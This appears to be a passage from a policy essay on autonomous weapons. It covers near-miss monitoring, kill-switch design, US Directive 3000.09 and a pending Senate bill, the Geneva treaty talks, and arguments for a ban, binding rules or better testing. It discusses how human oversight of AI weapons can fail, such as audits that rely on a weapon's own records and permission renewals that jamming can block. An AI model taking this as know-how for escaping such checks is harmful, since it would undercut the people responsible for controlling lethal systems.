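Monitoring can catch what has changed since the tests, such as new terrain, a new kind of civilian vehicle or a feedback loop that takes weeks to build up. But it usually catches these changes only after they have caused some harm or nearly caused some.

Suppose an army sends people to inspect the results of one strike in ten, chosen at random. Each wrong strike then has a one in ten chance of being inspected, so on average the army will have made ten wrong strikes by the time it discovers one. That average is the same whether the weapon is wrong 1% of the time or 0.01% of the time, although the ten wrong strikes take longer to happen at the lower rate.

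Recording near misses helps an army detect faults much sooner. Suppose a weapon almost attacks civilians ten times for each time it does attack them. If the army examines a tenth of these near misses, it will on average have made about one wrong strike by the time it finds the first sign of trouble. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

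None of these checks work if the inspection relies on the weapon's own records. Analysts counted burnt tractors as military vehicles, and any audit that used the same video would miss the mistake.

Once an army finds a fault, it has to reach every copy of the software. Drones out of radio contact can't receive a fix or an order to stop, so the army could set their permission to attack to expire unless somebody renews it, say once a day. An enemy could then disarm the fleet by jamming the renewals. The army also has to repeat the trials after it fixes the software.

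### What US policy requires now

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 contains most of these measures. It requires realistic testing against an enemy that adapts, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before giving the second approval, the officials must verify that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that tests have shown its software can be corrected quickly. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or setting requires a new review. It would be hard to say when a weapon that learns in use had changed enough to need one.

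The directive has considerable gaps. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, nor do supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons and other objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations or to systems that aren't weapons, such as agents that order supplies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

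The directive requires an "acceptable" risk of unintended attacks, rather than the lowest possible risk, while the weapon still does its job. It does not specify how much risk is acceptable. In 2016, the United States told the UN that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting.

A replacement is overdue. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The new text was not public by late September, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, and it seems not to have appeared since. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026).

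Other decisions favour speed. A memo of 28 September tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay when they approve counter-drone systems, and allows interim approval when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of the weapons. Delay leads to deaths when enemy drones are already attacking, but a short test can easily make a risk look low, since even 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

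The Senate bill would write the existing review process into law and require weapons to let operators intervene or stop them. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the results, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not settled the final bill by mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

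### Where the Geneva talks stand

International talks have produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

After a week of UN talks on AI weapons in Geneva, countries agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).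 The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for more.

The delegates have a text to work from. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported that a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible agreement before the conference, without deciding its legal status. US and Russian diplomats reportedly weakened that text in the last 15 hours of talks in early September by removing requirements that AI weapons be "predictable and reliable" and that a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. This account relies on anonymous sources in a Washington Post article that Segye Ilbo summarised, and neither government answered the newspaper's questions. If the account is accurate, the United States opposed putting some safeguards into an international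 text that resemble those in its own directive.

### A ban, binding rules or better testing

Campaigners for a ban mostly want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The coalition Stop Killer Robots would outlaw those that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International call for a treaty to be negotiated within a year. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and restrict other uses to military objectives.

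A practical argument for banning AI-controlled weapons from targeting people is that a surrendering soldier can look much like one who is still fighting, and no realistic number of trials would show that a weapon always tells them apart. The ban would not address decision-support systems such as Maven, whose users also make fatal mistakes. Opponents can reply that software might one day misidentify people less often than soldiers do, and a ban would then lead to more deaths.

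Governments that favour binding rules would have more room to compromise, because a treaty could set limits on area, time and targets without outlawing a whole class of weapons. Inspectors would find it hard to check those limits, since a software update could quickly remove them, but a country that accepted them would at least have to train its forces and write its contracts accordingly.

The case for relying on existing law is that it already requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. On this view, the priority is to test weapons well enough to show that armies can use them lawfully. The Red Cross objects that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes the law hard to follow. The difficulty of detecting rare failures through testing supports that objection,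 though less strongly for a weapon that attacks only radars in a small area for ten minutes. National testing also doesn't cover weapons that armed groups build themselves. Mother Jones reported that Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, says some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or make.

A more optimistic view is that military institutions will confine AI to well-defined tasks even without new law, because commanders don't want weapons they can't predict. Some evidence supports this. The Pentagon's principles call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses", and Anduril's Altius drones reportedly leave the final decision to an operator. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a chosen target without a data link, but operators still mostly flew them by hand until the final dive.

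That restraint is harder to maintain in war. Jamming has already led Ukrainian drone pilots to hand control to AI for the last 500 metres, and the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams shortly before it needed them. Limiting an AI to a narrow task doesn't guarantee that it will behave as expected either, as PACE's slow handling of urgent orders suggests.
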